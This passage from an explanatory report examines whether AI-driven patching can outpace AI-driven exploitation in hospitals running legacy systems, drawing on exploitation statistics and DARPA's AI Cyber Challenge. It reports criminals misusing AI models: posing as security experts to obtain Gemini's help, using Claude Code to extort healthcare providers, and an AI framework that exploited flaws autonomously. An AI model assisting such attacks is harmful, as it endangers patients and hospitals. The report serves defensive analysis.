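# Can AI-driven patching keep pace with AI-driven exploitation in hospitals that run old systems?

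## How a software flaw in a hospital gets found, fixed and closed

Patching means changing installed software to remove flaws that an attacker could use. Hospitals have to patch office computers, patient record systems, and a lot of other equipment, such as infusion pumps, bedside monitors and scanners. This has always been slow. AI systems now find large numbers of flaws and write many of the repairs, but attackers have the same kind of tools. Whether hospitals become safer depends on how long each flaw stays usable on hospital machines.

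A *vulnerability*, or flaw, is a mistake in software or its design that lets someone make the software do something it should not. An *exploit* is a working method for using a vulnerability, and a flaw counts as exploited once someone has used it in a real attack. A *zero-day* is a vulnerability the software's maker does not know about, so no fix exists yet. A *patch* is a change to software that removes a vulnerability. *Firmware* is the software built into a device, and makers usually supply it without its source code, the readable text that programmers work on. *End of support* is the date after which a maker no longer issues security patches for a product.

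Flaws that become public usually get a *CVE*, a numbered entry in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs a database that adds detail to those entries. NIST is now asking how to revise it in response to AI, according to *Hacking Healthcare* (2026), Health-ISAC's security newsletter for health organisations.

### Why an outage harms patients

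Hospital staff use computers to look up allergies, read scans, get lab results and dispense drugs. When the computers stop, treatment slows or stops too, but patients having a stroke or cardiac arrest need it immediately. On April 6, 2026, a cyberattack on Brockton Hospital in Massachusetts closed the emergency room, and patients who had arrived for chemotherapy had to go home. Andrea Downing, a patient advocate and security researcher, describes the attack in her STAT opinion piece *Health care's biggest cybersecurity vulnerability is structural* (2026).

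Anecdotes like this do not show how many people die. The best measurement comes from *Hacked to Pieces?* (Neprash, McGlave and Nikpay, 2026), a study of ransomware, malicious software that locks an organisation out of its own systems so that attackers can demand payment. Hospitals under attack turn some patients away, so the patients they treat during an attack differ from those they treated before it. The study therefore looks at people who were already in hospital when the attack began. It compares deaths among them with deaths among patients the same hospital had discharged in the previous five weeks, then subtracts the same gap at similar hospitals in the state that were not attacked. This subtraction is needed because people still in hospital tend to be sicker than people who have already gone home. An earlier working paper by McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay describes the data, which cover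 74 attacks on 163 US hospitals between 2016 and 2021, matched to claims from Medicare, the public insurance scheme that mainly covers people over 65.

In the final estimates in their appendix, Neprash and colleagues find that the attacks raised in-hospital mortality by 1.27 percentage points from a base of 3.74%, an increase of about a third. When the comparison group was hospitals attacked later, the rise was 1.40 points from a base of 3.64%. The effects are large but imprecisely estimated. The standard error on the first figure implies a range of very roughly 0.4 to 2.1 points, and excluding the two largest attacks makes the estimate less certain, though not much smaller. The working paper also reports that in the first week, outpatient imaging revenue fell by 44% and 26% fewer emergency patients arrived by ambulance.

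Ambulances diverted from an attacked hospital go to others nearby. When ransomware hit four San Diego hospitals in 2021, median waiting-room time at nearby hospitals rose by 48%, and the number of patients who left without being seen more than doubled. Cybersecurity Dive reported these figures in August 2026 from a talk by two of the doctors who studied the attack. The same doctors found worse outcomes for cardiac arrest patients near attacked hospitals. Neprash and colleagues found no significant rise in deaths among patients already admitted to neighbouring hospitals. Both results can be right, because a crowded emergency room is most dangerous to patients who have just arrived.

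*Unveiling Patient-Level Harms and At-Risk Clinical Groups During Hospital Cyberattacks* (Straw, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) provides a broader catalogue of 316 reported harms, drawn from 59 published studies and from Reddit posts. It helps show who is at risk: patients who need treatment within minutes or hours, and those, such as cancer and diabetes patients, who depend on digital systems for their care and can decline quickly. The catalogue cannot provide a death rate, and more than half of its entries come from Reddit.

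### Six steps from a flaw to a protected machine

The process of closing a flaw in hospital software can be divided into six steps: someone finds it, someone confirms it, the maker writes a fix, the maker tests and releases the fix, the hospital installs it, and the machine is protected. A 2023 guide from the US health sector's coordinating council uses three stages (identifying the issue, developing the patch, and installing and testing it), according to Industrial Cyber's *US HSCC releases HIC-MaLTS guide to help healthcare sector manage cyber risks*. Using six steps makes it easier to see where the time goes.

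The maker's own staff, an outside researcher, an AI system or a criminal might find the flaw, and they all use much the same methods. They read the code or use *fuzzing*, which means feeding a program huge numbers of altered inputs until it crashes. An honest finder normally tells the maker privately and publishes the details only after a set time, a practice called *coordinated disclosure*. A crash or a suspicious line of code may be harmless, so a maker with many reports has to sort the real flaws from the false alarms before starting on a repair.

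Whoever holds the source code has to write the fix. This can take two rounds, because commercial products contain a lot of code that their sellers did not write. When the maintainers of a shared component release a fix, known as an *upstream patch*, every company that built the component into a product still has to add the fix, retest the product and release its own update.

*Guide to Enterprise Patch Management Planning* (Souppaya and Scarfone, 2022), written for NIST, describes the work involved in installing a patch. The organisation has to know which of its machines run the affected software, decide how urgent the patch is, find a time when each machine can be out of use, check that the patch is genuine and, ideally, test it first. Careful testing lowers the risk that a patch breaks something, but it gives attackers more time. Because of this trade-off, many organisations put off routine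 patches, and an emergency patch then takes longer because it depends on the earlier ones.

An installed patch does not always protect a machine. Some patches do nothing until the machine restarts. The flaw can also return later if someone restores an old version from a backup or resets a device to its factory state. Souppaya and Scarfone therefore list verification and monitoring as separate jobs.

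A hospital can also protect a machine without patching it. In Zorz's interview *Slow security in a hospital doesn't stop attackers, it stops doctors* (2026), the computer scientist Evangelos Markatos of the University of Crete said that updating a 15-year-old medical device can disrupt care or void its safety certification. Hospitals may instead take such devices off the internet, isolate them on their own section of the network and watch the traffic. These protections, called *compensating controls*, are second-best because the flaw is still there for anyone who gets past them.

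The table shows who usually controls each step. Contracts vary, so the entries describe the common arrangement.

| Step | Office computer | Records system bought from a vendor | Bedside or imaging device |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the flaw | Anyone | Anyone who can get at the software | Anyone who can get hold of the device or its firmware |
| Confirm it | Software maker | Vendor | Device maker |
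| Write the fix | Software maker | Vendor, sometimes after an upstream patch | Device maker, sometimes after an upstream patch |
| Test and release it | Software maker | Vendor | Device maker, sometimes with a regulator's clearance |
| Install it | Hospital | Vendor if it hosts the system, otherwise the hospital | Device maker, or the hospital with the maker's approval |
| Protect the machine | Hospital | Vendor if it hosts the system, otherwise the hospital | Hospital, through the network around the device |

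A hospital can patch an office computer once the maker releases the patch. It has less freedom with a records system. Downing compares a hospital that wants to patch its health records system to a homeowner trying to reinforce a levee that belongs to the county, because the hospital has to wait for the vendor's patch and for compatibility testing. If the vendor runs the software on its own servers, it can install the patch itself.

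Devices are the hardest case. Souppaya and Scarfone mention contracts under which only the manufacturer may patch a heavily regulated machine, after testing and certification, and they warn that customers who patch it themselves may void the warranty and lose future support. The hospital owns the scanner and is responsible for the patient in it, but often it can change only the scanner's network connection without permission. If the product is past its end of support, the manufacturer will normally never write the fix, and the hospital can only use compensating controls or replace the device.

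### What a published patch gives away

A patch protects only those who install it, and its release can help attackers find the flaw it fixes. Anyone can compare the old and new versions of the program, and the changes point to where the flaw was. The maker's announcement often narrows the search further. An attacker who did not know about the flaw can start working on an exploit within a day, knowing where the flaw is and which products contain it.

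Risk usually rises when a vulnerability becomes public, as Souppaya and Scarfone note, but only for machines that have not yet received the patch. By May 2025 the time between disclosure and exploitation had shrunk to days, according to Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which judged in *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027* that AI would almost certainly shorten it further. Keeping patches secret would not solve the problem, because customers cannot install a fix they do not have, and someone else may find the same flaw in the meantime.

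### What "keeping pace" means

A machine's *exposure window* for a flaw runs from the day attackers first have a working exploit to the day the machine is protected. If the machine is protected first, there is no window. Hospitals keep pace if this window does not grow as AI speeds up both exploitation and patching.

This standard is stricter than it sounds, because a hospital can patch sooner and still be exposed for longer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a maker learns of a flaw privately and takes 60 days to write, test and release a patch, which the hospital takes another 90 days to install. Attackers learn of the flaw from the patch and need 30 days to build an exploit, so the machine is exposed from day 90 to day 150, a window of 60 days. Now suppose that AI cuts the maker's time to 10 days and the attackers' to one, while the hospital still needs 90. The patch is installed 50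 days sooner, but the window now runs from day 11 to day 100, which is 89 days.

The maker's improvement did not shorten the window because the attackers and the hospital both started work when the patch was released. The window was the time the hospital took to install the patch minus the time the attackers took to develop an exploit. It grew because the attackers had sped up and the hospital had not.

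Faster patch-writing does help when attackers are already using the flaw on the day the maker hears of it. The window then includes the maker's work as well as the hospital's, and the same improvement cuts what remains of it from that day from 150 days to 100. How much a hospital gains from AI-written patches therefore depends partly on how many of the important flaws were found first by attackers.

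Claims that AI defence is keeping up with attack can refer to any of three tests, and they are easy to mix up:

- **Finding:** do defenders discover flaws as fast as attackers do? The usual evidence is a count of flaws.
- **Fixing:** do makers produce working patches as fast as attackers produce exploits? The evidence is the time from a confirmed report to a released patch.
- **Protecting:** do actual machines become safe before attackers can use the flaw on them? The evidence has to come from hospitals, machine by machine.

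Success at finding and fixing flaws does not necessarily mean hospitals are protected. DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, a US government contest for programs that find and patch flaws without human help, tested finding and fixing but had no hospital machines to protect. Finding more flaws can even make protection harder for a while. If defenders find a thousand flaws and makers publish a thousand patches, attackers can use those patches to learn how to attack a hospital that installs them slowly, including through flaws they would not have found alone. Downing cites Marcus Hutchins, the researcher who stopped the WannaCry ransomware in 2017, who puts it more bluntly. He says flaws stay unpatched because nobody is paying to have them patched fast enough, and that finding them was never the problem. That is too strong as a general rule, since nobody can patch a zero-day, but it is hard to dispute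 for a flaw whose patch has been available for a year.

Protection will also differ from one machine to the next. The NCSC expected a divide between systems that keep pace with AI-enabled threats and a large proportion that do not. Downing thinks hospitals will split similarly, because big academic centres have security teams and some leverage over their vendors, while community and rural hospitals run older equipment with smaller IT staffs and less bargaining power.

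## The first known criminal zero-day made with AI, and how fast attackers now move

A hospital's exposure window opens when attackers have a working exploit. AI can make that happen sooner by helping criminals find unknown flaws or exploit ones that a maker has just published. By the end of 2026, investigators had seen attackers try both.

### The exploit Google found in May 2026

On May 11, 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reported that criminals had built an exploit for a previously unknown flaw, probably with the help of an AI model. It was the first such case that Google's team for tracking hackers had identified. Several well-known criminal groups were planning to attack a large number of systems at once. Among the exploits tied to the plan, Google's analysts found a script for getting past two-factor authentication, the second login check that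 people usually pass with a code from their phone. The script targeted a popular open-source tool for administering computers through a web browser.

The flaw was a logic error in which the code trusted something it should have checked. Fuzzing tends to miss such errors because the program runs as written and doesn't crash. A language model can compare what the code does with what its developers evidently meant, and Google considers the leading models good at spotting contradictions between the two. However, the exploit only worked for someone who already had a valid username and password.

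Google inferred the use of AI from the script, which had detailed help menus, tidy textbook formatting and many explanatory comments like those in programming tutorials. It also included an invented severity score for the flaw. Security organisations rate published flaws on a standard scale, but this one was unpublished and had no official rating. Google had "high confidence" that the criminals had used an AI model both to find the flaw and to turn it into an exploit, but it did not think they had used its own model, Gemini.

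The published evidence that AI wrote the exploit is stronger than the evidence that AI found the flaw. The comments and help menus show how the script was written, but a criminal could have found the flaw by reading the code and then asked a model to write the exploit. Google's evidence for AI discovery is the type of flaw, which language models are better suited to finding than older testing tools are. That makes AI discovery plausible, though human reviewers also find logic errors.

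Google told the tool's vendor about the flaw and worked with the vendor to disrupt the operation. Google wrote that finding the exploit early "may have prevented its use", and it reported no victims. It did not name the tool, the criminals or the AI model. It also did not say when the criminals found the flaw or when the vendor released a fix, so outsiders cannot work out how long the tool's users were exposed.

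Those users' only protection, if they had any, was that Google's analysts obtained the exploit before the attack started. This was lucky, and hospitals cannot rely on learning about zero-days this way.

### AI and flaws that already have a patch

Most of the attacker activity with AI that is relevant to hospitals involves flaws that are already public. Google Threat Intelligence Group describes a North Korean group, APT45, that sent a model thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse catalogued flaws and check whether exploits for them worked. Google judged that the group could hardly have managed so many exploits without AI. Another group posed as security experts to get Gemini's help in searching the firmware of network equipment. Infusion pumps differ from routers, but they are also small computers whose owners rarely inspect the software inside.

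Six months later the automation had gone further. Markovic (2026), in *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits with no human in the loop*, reports that Google and its incident-response firm Mandiant had found an AI framework exploiting patched flaws in real attacks without human input. Arghire (2026), in *AI Framework Autonomously Weaponized Flaws in Real Attacks, Google Says*, also reports that the attacks were real. Attacks on patched flaws matter more for hospitals than the zero-day in May, because hospitals are often slow to install patches.

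It is less clear how common such attacks are. The security company Rapid7 found AI playing an operational part in 8% of the threat reports it tracked between July and September 2026 (Pogorelec, 2026, *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure*). In the well-documented cases, people still chose the targets and AI helped carry out the attack. Rapid7's Christiaan Beek said that company boards often confuse the boom in AI-driven discovery with a boom in exploitation, which "hasn't materialized". The 8% is probably an undercount, because investigators can miss the use of AI. The criminals in Google's case left the tutorial comments in their script, but others could delete them. Still, the undercount would have to be very large for most attacks to involve AI.

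### How soon attackers use a published flaw

Several companies measure the time between a flaw's publication and its first use in an attack. Their figures range from 3 to 80 days, mostly because they count different things.

VulnCheck, an American security company, catalogues flaws that attackers are known to have used. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) reports that the median time from the publication of a flaw's CVE to the earliest evidence of exploitation fell from 120 days for flaws added in 2025 to 80 days for those added in the first half of 2026. Old flaws that attackers first exploit months or years after publication raise the median.

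Rapid7 found an average of three days between disclosure and exploitation, with 71% of exploitation happening in the first week. Pogorelec reports that this covers high-severity flaws, and that the company tracked only 43 newly exploited ones in the quarter. The figures are a good guide to how fast attackers exploit a serious new flaw that they want to use, but they don't apply well to the average flaw, which nobody attacks.

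| Measured by | What the figure counts | Earlier | Latest |
|---|---|---|---|
| VulnCheck | Median days from CVE publication to first known exploitation, old flaws included | 120 (2025) | 80 (first half of 2026) |
| VulnCheck | Share of newly listed exploited flaws attacked on or before the day of publication | 23.6% (2024), 29.0% (2025) | 23.4% (first half of 2026) |
| VulnCheck | Flaws exploited within 31 days of publication, per half-year | 196 (2024), 194 (2025) | About 200 (first half of 2026) |
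| Rapid7 | Average days from disclosure to exploitation, high-severity flaws | | 3 (third quarter of 2026) |
| Google | Zero-days exploited per month | 8 (2025) | 11 (January to August 2026) |

The best-known figure for 2023 is Mandiant's average time to exploitation of five days, measured around the release of the patch, down from 32 days in 2021 and 2022. The difference between Mandiant's five days and Rapid7's three cannot be read as a trend, because the two companies look at different flaws and start counting from different events. The figures do indicate that attackers were already using some serious flaws within days in 2023, before AI models were much help to them.

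VulnCheck's own figures are also mixed. *State of Exploitation 2026* (Garrity, 2026) reports that the share of exploited flaws that attackers used on or before publication day rose from 23.6% in 2024 to about 29% in 2025. That share then fell back. The number of flaws exploited within a month of publication has hardly changed since 2024, so a surge of attacks in the first days does not explain the drop in the median. More of the drop seems to come from flaws that attackers used to leave alone for several months.

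For a slow hospital, that is the part of the range that matters. Take the hospital from the earlier example, which needs 90 days to install a patch, and assume the patch comes out on the day the CVE does. In 2025, attackers took longer than 90 days to start on more than half of the flaws they newly exploited, so this hospital would usually have been ready. In the first half of 2026 they started on half of them within 80 days, and it would usually have been late. The hospital did nothing differently. (These are first attacks anywhere in the world, so any one hospital may have somewhat longer.)

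Google's data show a clearer rise in attacks on published flaws. Markovic (2026), in *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want*, reports that Google counted 141 exploited flaws between January and August 2026, against 127 in all of 2025. If these totals include the zero-days counted in the monthly averages, roughly 96 of the 2025 flaws and 88 of the 2026 ones were zero-days. The remaining flaws, about 31 in 2025 and 53 in 2026, were already public, so the number of published flaws exploited each month rose from fewer than three to more than six. The averages are rounded and the counts are small, but Google's researchers also attribute most of the growth to flaws that were already public. They think AI may be making it easier to work backwards from a patch to an exploit, though the counts alone cannot confirm this.

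In one case in early 2026, an AI research agent working for defenders found a serious flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access software, which support staff use to control computers from elsewhere. According to Markovic, one group of attackers was exploiting the flaw within four days of its disclosure, and five more groups were doing so within seven.

Attackers also move quickly against health software. In November 2026 VulnCheck set up decoy servers running OpenEMR, an open-source health records system, and attackers began exploiting five new flaws in it within 24 hours of the flaws being assigned CVEs. *OpenEMR Electronic Health Record Platform Under Siege* (Baines, 2026) reports more than 1,000 attacks over 23 days from just 12 internet addresses. The decoys held no patient records, but like some real clinics' systems, they were reachable from the internet.

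### A hundred thousand flaws, of which attackers use a few

Known flaws are increasing much faster than attacks. VulnCheck counted 100,222 new CVEs for 2026 by November 13, according to KIberblick's *100.000 CVEs* (2026), and another tracker had 97,664 the next morning. The total for 2025 was 48,150. In late September, Greig (2026) reported in The Record that experts expected 96,000 for all of 2026. Both counts had already passed that with more than six weeks left in the year. *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu'en 2025* (Loupia, 2026) reports that VulnCheck thinks researchers found most of these flaws with the help of AI.

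About 1.4% of that number are known to have been exploited. VulnCheck's catalogue lists 1,363 such flaws for 2026 up to mid-November. That works out to about 316 new CVEs and a little over four newly exploited flaws per day.

VulnCheck calculates the 1.4% by dividing the number of flaws newly found to be exploited in a period, whatever year they date from, by the number of CVEs published in that period. A 2019 flaw that criminals first used in 2026 counts in the numerator but not the denominator. The percentage is therefore not the chance that attackers will ever use a given 2026 flaw, and some of this year's flaws will first be exploited years from now.

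The share of published flaws that are exploited can also fall when attackers' behaviour hasn't changed. More organisations can now issue CVE numbers, and when they do, the published total rises and the exploited share falls. This is partly why the public scoreboard Zero Day Clock does not divide one count by the other. The share fell from a peak of 2.7% in the second half of 2023 to 1.4% in the first half of 2026, and Garrity attributes the latest drop to the number of CVEs growing much faster than the number of exploited flaws. Google saw attacks on an even smaller share, 0.23% of the flaws published in 2026, or about one in 431.

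A steady share of a growing total still means more exploited flaws. Garrity listed 495 newly exploited flaws for the first half of 2026, or about 83 a month. If the November figure of 1,363 uses the same definition, VulnCheck added another 868 in the next four and a half months, or more than 190 a month. The share stayed near 1.4% because the number of published flaws also jumped.

Even so, because attackers use only a small share of flaws, a defender can benefit from choosing what to patch first. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 3,000 of the year's flaws affect a hospital's computers and that its staff can rush 300 patches, leaving the rest for the normal schedule. At the usual rate of 1.4%, attackers somewhere will use about 42 of those flaws. If the staff chose at random, they would rush patches for about four of the 42. If they knew which flaws attackers would use, they could rush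 patches for all 42. No one can choose that well, but better choices would let the staff fix more of the 42 early with the same 300 patches.

The proportion will vary by hospital. A third of the exploited flaws in VulnCheck's half-year list were in content management systems, the software behind ordinary websites. Many of those were in WordPress plugins, which a hospital scanner does not run. But attackers also keep targeting the firewalls and remote-access equipment at the edge of a network, which every hospital has.

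In June 2026 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued rules for choosing which flaws to fix first. According to KIberblick's summary, the choice depends on whether attackers can reach the machine from the internet, whether the flaw is on CISA's list of exploited flaws, whether an attack can be fully automated, and how much control it gives the attacker. In the worst case an agency has three days to fix the flaw and must also check whether someone has already broken in. The rules bind only federal agencies, but hospitals can use the same criteria. A hospital that knows what machines it has can judge better than any outside company which of them attackers can reach from the internet.

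Choosing which flaws to patch first works less well when the warning comes late. Attackers had used almost a quarter of VulnCheck's newly listed flaws by the day the CVE came out, so a hospital relying on a list of exploited flaws can only hurry to patch these after attacks have begun. The lists are also incomplete. VulnCheck saw attacks on 61 flaws against its decoys in the first half of 2026, but CISA had listed only 12 of them. At the time of Baines's report, CISA's list contained no OpenEMR flaws, so a clinic that used OpenEMR and patched strictly by that list would have left its records system for later.

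A hospital that has to wait for a device maker's patch can still use what it knows about current attacks to decide which devices to isolate first.

### How attackers get into hospitals

Many attacks on hospitals do not begin with an unpatched flaw. *The State of Ransomware in Healthcare 2025* reports a survey by the security company Sophos of 292 healthcare providers hit by ransomware. Exploited flaws were the most common technical cause, at 33% of attacks, overtaking stolen passwords, which had led in the two previous years. These figures rely on the victims' own accounts, and some victims never learn how the attackers got in, but they suggest that about two thirds of the attacks started some other way.

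Verizon's 2025 *Data Breach Investigations Report* shows a similar pattern across all industries. Attackers got in through stolen login details in 22% of breaches, exploited flaws in 20% and phishing (tricking people with fake messages) in 16%. The share for exploited flaws had grown by about a third in a year. The 2026 edition describes a further increase in the number of flaws that organisations must patch urgently, according to Tenable (2026), a security company that supplied some of the report's data.

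The largest attack on American healthcare began in February 2024, when criminals used a stolen password to log in to a remote-access portal at Change Healthcare, a UnitedHealth subsidiary that processes claims and payments for much of the country. UnitedHealth's chief executive, Andrew Witty, told Congress that the portal did not have two-factor authentication. The criminals did not need a software flaw to get in, so no patch would have kept them out. They spent nine days inside the network before they released the ransomware. The breach exposed data on about 190 million people, and 74% of hospitals in an American Hospital Association survey reported direct effects on patient care.

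A second login check probably would have, but the criminals in Google's May case had learned to get around that kind of protection. Their exploit needed a working password, but passwords are not scarce. In September 2026, The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Agents Compromise Thousands of Credentials in Under Six Hours* (2026) described a criminal whose team of AI agents collected thousands of login details from other organisations in that time. An attacker who has a stolen password and can exploit a flaw in the login system can get into systems that neither would open alone.

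Patching still matters when attackers break in with a stolen password. Someone who logs in as a nurse or a contractor usually has limited access at first, and unpatched machines inside the network are one way to get more. The BeyondTrust attackers, for example, later gave themselves higher privileges and copied out data. Quick patching can't prevent the theft of a password, but it can keep that theft from leading to a hospital shutdown.

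### AI in attacks on healthcare

The clearest documented case appears in an August 2025 threat intelligence report from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. The report described a criminal who had used Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, to steal data from at least 17 organisations and extort money from them. The victims included healthcare providers and emergency services, none of which Anthropic named. The criminal used Claude to scout for targets, collect passwords, get into networks, and help decide which data to take and how much to demand. Some demands exceeded $500,000. The criminal threatened to publish the data but did not lock the victims' computers, so the attack differed from the ransomware outages that Neprash and colleagues linked to patient deaths.

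The evidence here is better than in Google's May case, because Anthropic runs the model and could see what the criminal had asked it to do, while Google had to work from the style of a script. But Anthropic's case provides little evidence about patching. AI helped one person attack many organisations, including a hospital or clinic, but the case does not show AI turning a new patch into an exploit and using it on a hospital.

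Other evidence suggests that connection but doesn't establish it. Rapid7 lists healthcare among the sectors that attackers targeted in the summer of 2026, and separately gives its 8% figure for AI, but Pogorelec does not report how much the two overlap. The speed of the attacks on the OpenEMR decoys is weak evidence that AI was involved, since attackers were automatically scanning the internet for newly published flaws long before language models could write code.

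A hospital that has been attacked would also struggle to tell whether AI was involved. It can see which accounts the attackers used and what they did to its machines, but a competent exploit leaves much the same traces whether a person or an AI wrote it. AI companies can see more, at least when attackers use their models instead of running one themselves. For now, the public count of AI-assisted attacks on healthcare depends heavily on what a few companies notice and decide to publish.

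## DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge: what the automated systems found and fixed

Defenders can also use AI to find flaws before criminals do and to write the patches. DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran the largest public test of this from 2023 to 2025. Its AI Cyber Challenge was a prize contest for fully automated systems. ARPA-H, a government agency that funds health research, joined in March 2024 and committed $20 million to the prizes and to getting the technology into use, according to its *Challenge showcases AI's power to secure America's health care*.

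Seven of the 42 teams reached the final, and DARPA announced the winners in August 2025. By DARPA's count, the seven systems found 54 planted flaws, patched 43 of them and took 45 minutes on average to submit a patch. In *SoK*, Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) reviewed the competition's records and tried simpler tools on the same flaws. They confirmed that the systems could find and patch flaws in real software, but found that a patch can pass every automatic test and still be wrong. One of the researchers, Taesoo Kim, led the winning team.

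### How the contest worked

The final ran for about 143 hours, or six days, during which the teams could not intervene. Each team had $85,000 of cloud computing and $50,000 of credit for commercial AI models. The systems worked on copies of open-source projects written in C or Java, including curl, which transfers data over the internet, and Wireshark, which inspects network traffic.

The organisers had planted 63 flaws in these copies. They wrote most of them by hand, modelling new flaws on old ones so that an AI model could not recall a published fix from its training data. A system had 12 hours to search a whole project in some tasks, and six hours to check one recent change to the code in others.

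An input that triggered a flaw, usually by crashing the program, earned up to 2 points, and a working patch earned up to 6. Systems could also earn a point for judging whether a warning from a code-scanning tool was genuine, and up to 7 for matching the crash, the patch and the warning that belonged to the same flaw. They lost as many points for a wrong match as they would have earned for a right one. The points available for crash inputs, patches and judgements fell over time, to half at the deadline. Andrew Carney, who managed the contest, said in a podcast episode, DARPA's *AIxCC* (2025), that it emphasised patches because many people were already working on automated discovery and the gap was in producing patches.

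The organisers also reduced a team's score for inaccurate submissions, multiplying the points for each task by 1 − (1 − *r*)⁴, where *r* is the share of the team's submissions that were accurate. A team that was right 90% of the time lost almost nothing, and one that was right half the time lost about 6%. The organisers kept the penalty light to encourage experiments, so a team could do well while submitting many bad patches, but a company that makes infusion pumps could not release patches that were wrong so often.

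A patch counted as successful only if it stopped every crash input that any team or the organisers had produced for that flaw and the program still passed its functional tests.

### How a cyber reasoning system works

A *cyber reasoning system* is a program that finds and patches flaws on its own. *OSS-CRS* (Chin, Kim and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to an earlier DARPA contest, which ran from 2014 to 2016. The AI Cyber Challenge added language models to the older tools.

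The main older tool is fuzzing. A fuzzer needs a *harness*, a small test program that feeds inputs into one part of the software. The fuzzer alters inputs at random, keeps the ones that reach new code, and alters those again. A second tool monitors memory and reports an error when the program reads or writes somewhere it shouldn't. This works well unless the software requires very specific input, such as a valid PDF or a piece of compressed data, which random changes almost never produce.

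A language model can read the code, work out what kind of input it expects and write a short script that produces it. The fuzzer then starts from that input. Most of the finalists also had models look for flaws directly, by listing suspicious places in the code and trying to write an input that would trigger a flaw in each. When an input came close but failed, a fuzzer could sometimes turn it into one that caused a crash.

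Once a system has a crash, it tries to write a patch:

1. A language model gets the crash report and the source code, and works out what went wrong. Some systems give this job to a separate model.
2. The model writes a change to the code.
3. The system rebuilds the program, runs the crash input again and, in most cases, runs the project's own tests.
4. If anything fails, the model sees the failure and tries again.
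5. If everything passes, the system checks that the patch doesn't duplicate an earlier one and submits it.

The teams did this differently. Atlantis, the winning system, had eight patching agents and took the first patch that passed. Artiphishell, built by the team Shellphish, fuzzed the patched program for another five minutes to see whether it would still crash. For flaws that were easy to see in the code but hard to trigger, three teams sometimes submitted a patch without having an input that crashed the program.

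### What the systems found and patched

Published success rates for the final differ because DARPA corrected the number of planted flaws from 70 to 63. Carney's prize-ceremony slides, *Announcing the Winners of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge*, use the earlier total. According to an editor's note to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), the competition's administrator later found the error. The numbers of flaws found and patched did not change.

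| | Share of 70 (first announced) | Share of 63 (corrected) |
|---|---|---|
| Planted flaws found: 54 | 77% | 86% |
| Planted flaws patched: 43 | 61% | 68% |

In its corrected text, DARPA also mistakenly says that teams patched 68% "of the vulnerabilities identified". The teams patched 68% of all the planted flaws and 80% of the ones they found.

In the semifinal a year earlier, the teams had found 37% of the planted flaws and patched 25%. Much of the improvement in the final is probably real, but the rules had also changed. In the semifinal, a team could submit a patch only for a flaw it had found, which held back systems that were better at patching than at finding.

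The 45-minute figure is the average time to submit a patch, down from two hours in the semifinal. It excludes the flaws that nobody patched, which were presumably harder. Large programs also take longer to compile. Atlantis had a self-imposed limit of 30 minutes per flaw, and for one flaw in Wireshark, compiling took up most of that time. As a result, it never finished a patch that one of its agents could write under laboratory conditions.

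Even so, 45 minutes is very fast. Software vendors took an average of 52 days to fix flaws in 2021, according to a figure from Google's Project Zero team cited in *PatchBench* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026). But those 52 days also include deciding which report to deal with first, testing the fix on every supported version and releasing it. AI can take over most of the work of writing the fix without shortening these other steps.

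DARPA's figure of $152 is, on Carney's slides, the cost of one successful task, which could be a crash input, a patch, a judgement on a warning or a correct match. It is not the price of a patch specifically. The teams spent about $359,000 in total, which would pay for roughly 2,360 successes at $152 each. That count must include many duplicates. One system, Lacrosse, produced over 1,200 crash inputs for a single flaw before it ran out of resources and crashed.

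Dividing the total of $359,000 by the 43 patched flaws gives about $8,300 per flaw. That overstates the cost of a patch because it includes the cost of finding the flaws and of seven teams doing the same work. Theori, which won an award for spending the least per flaw patched, spent about $31,800 and produced 20 accurate patches, or around $1,600 per patch. Neither figure includes the two years the teams spent building their systems.

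The systems also found flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA first reported 18, six in C projects and 12 in Java, with 11 patches, all for Java. It published that count while the organisers were still telling the projects' maintainers about the flaws. Zhang and colleagues, working from the competition database, list 25 real flaws in ten projects and report that the teams patched 12 of them. The sample is small, but the lack of C patches in DARPA's first count is relevant to hospitals because makers usually write the software inside devices in C.

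### How much of this needed AI

Tools that existed before language models could find about half of the planted flaws. Zhang and colleagues ran an ordinary fuzzer for up to six hours on the parts of each project that contained planted flaws, and it found 34 of the 63. Its task was easier than that of the contest systems, which had to work out where to look and deal with many projects at once. The organisers had also made some of the C flaws easy to find, because they wanted to test patching.

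The fuzzer found 30 of 40 flaws in C but only 4 of 23 in Java. The contest systems found 22 flaws that it missed, including 14 in Java. Some of these needed an input with a particular structure, such as a spreadsheet file, and others sat behind a check that random inputs would almost never pass. Zhang and colleagues credit language models with most of the contest systems' advantage over the fuzzer. One team added only language models to basic fuzzing and found several flaws that the fuzzer had missed.

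Reliability mattered at least as much as clever techniques. Trail of Bits and Theori, which finished second and third, were close to the lead early in the final, but their systems stopped submitting partway through. Another team scored well for finding flaws but got only 14 points for patches because of a bug in its submission software. Zhang and colleagues estimate that a system that applied the basic techniques without breaking down would have finished in the top three.

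The table gives each team's result, with the share of its patches that the organisers' scoring counted as accurate.

| Team | Final score | Patches counted | Accurate | Spent on computing and AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | 392.8 | 37 | 83.8% | $103,300 |
| Trail of Bits | 219.4 | 24 | 79.2% | $39,600 |
| Theori | 210.7 | 63 | 31.7% | $31,800 |
| All You Need IS A Fuzzing Brain | 153.7 | 60 | 23.3% | $75,400 |
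| Shellphish | 135.9 | 11 | 100% | $57,800 |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | 105.0 | 4 | 75.0% | $39,800 |
| Lacrosse | 9.6 | 3 | 33.3% | $7,800 |

The organisers also counted a patch as inaccurate if other patches already covered the same flaws, so an inaccurate patch in this table was not necessarily harmful. The two lowest rates among the larger teams came mainly from bursts of bad submissions on one or two tasks. The organisers excluded patches that failed the functional tests, which makes the rates look better. Shellphish's 100% is based on 11 patches. Without the accuracy penalty, Theori would have finished second, ahead of Trail of Bits.

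### Patches that pass every test and are still wrong

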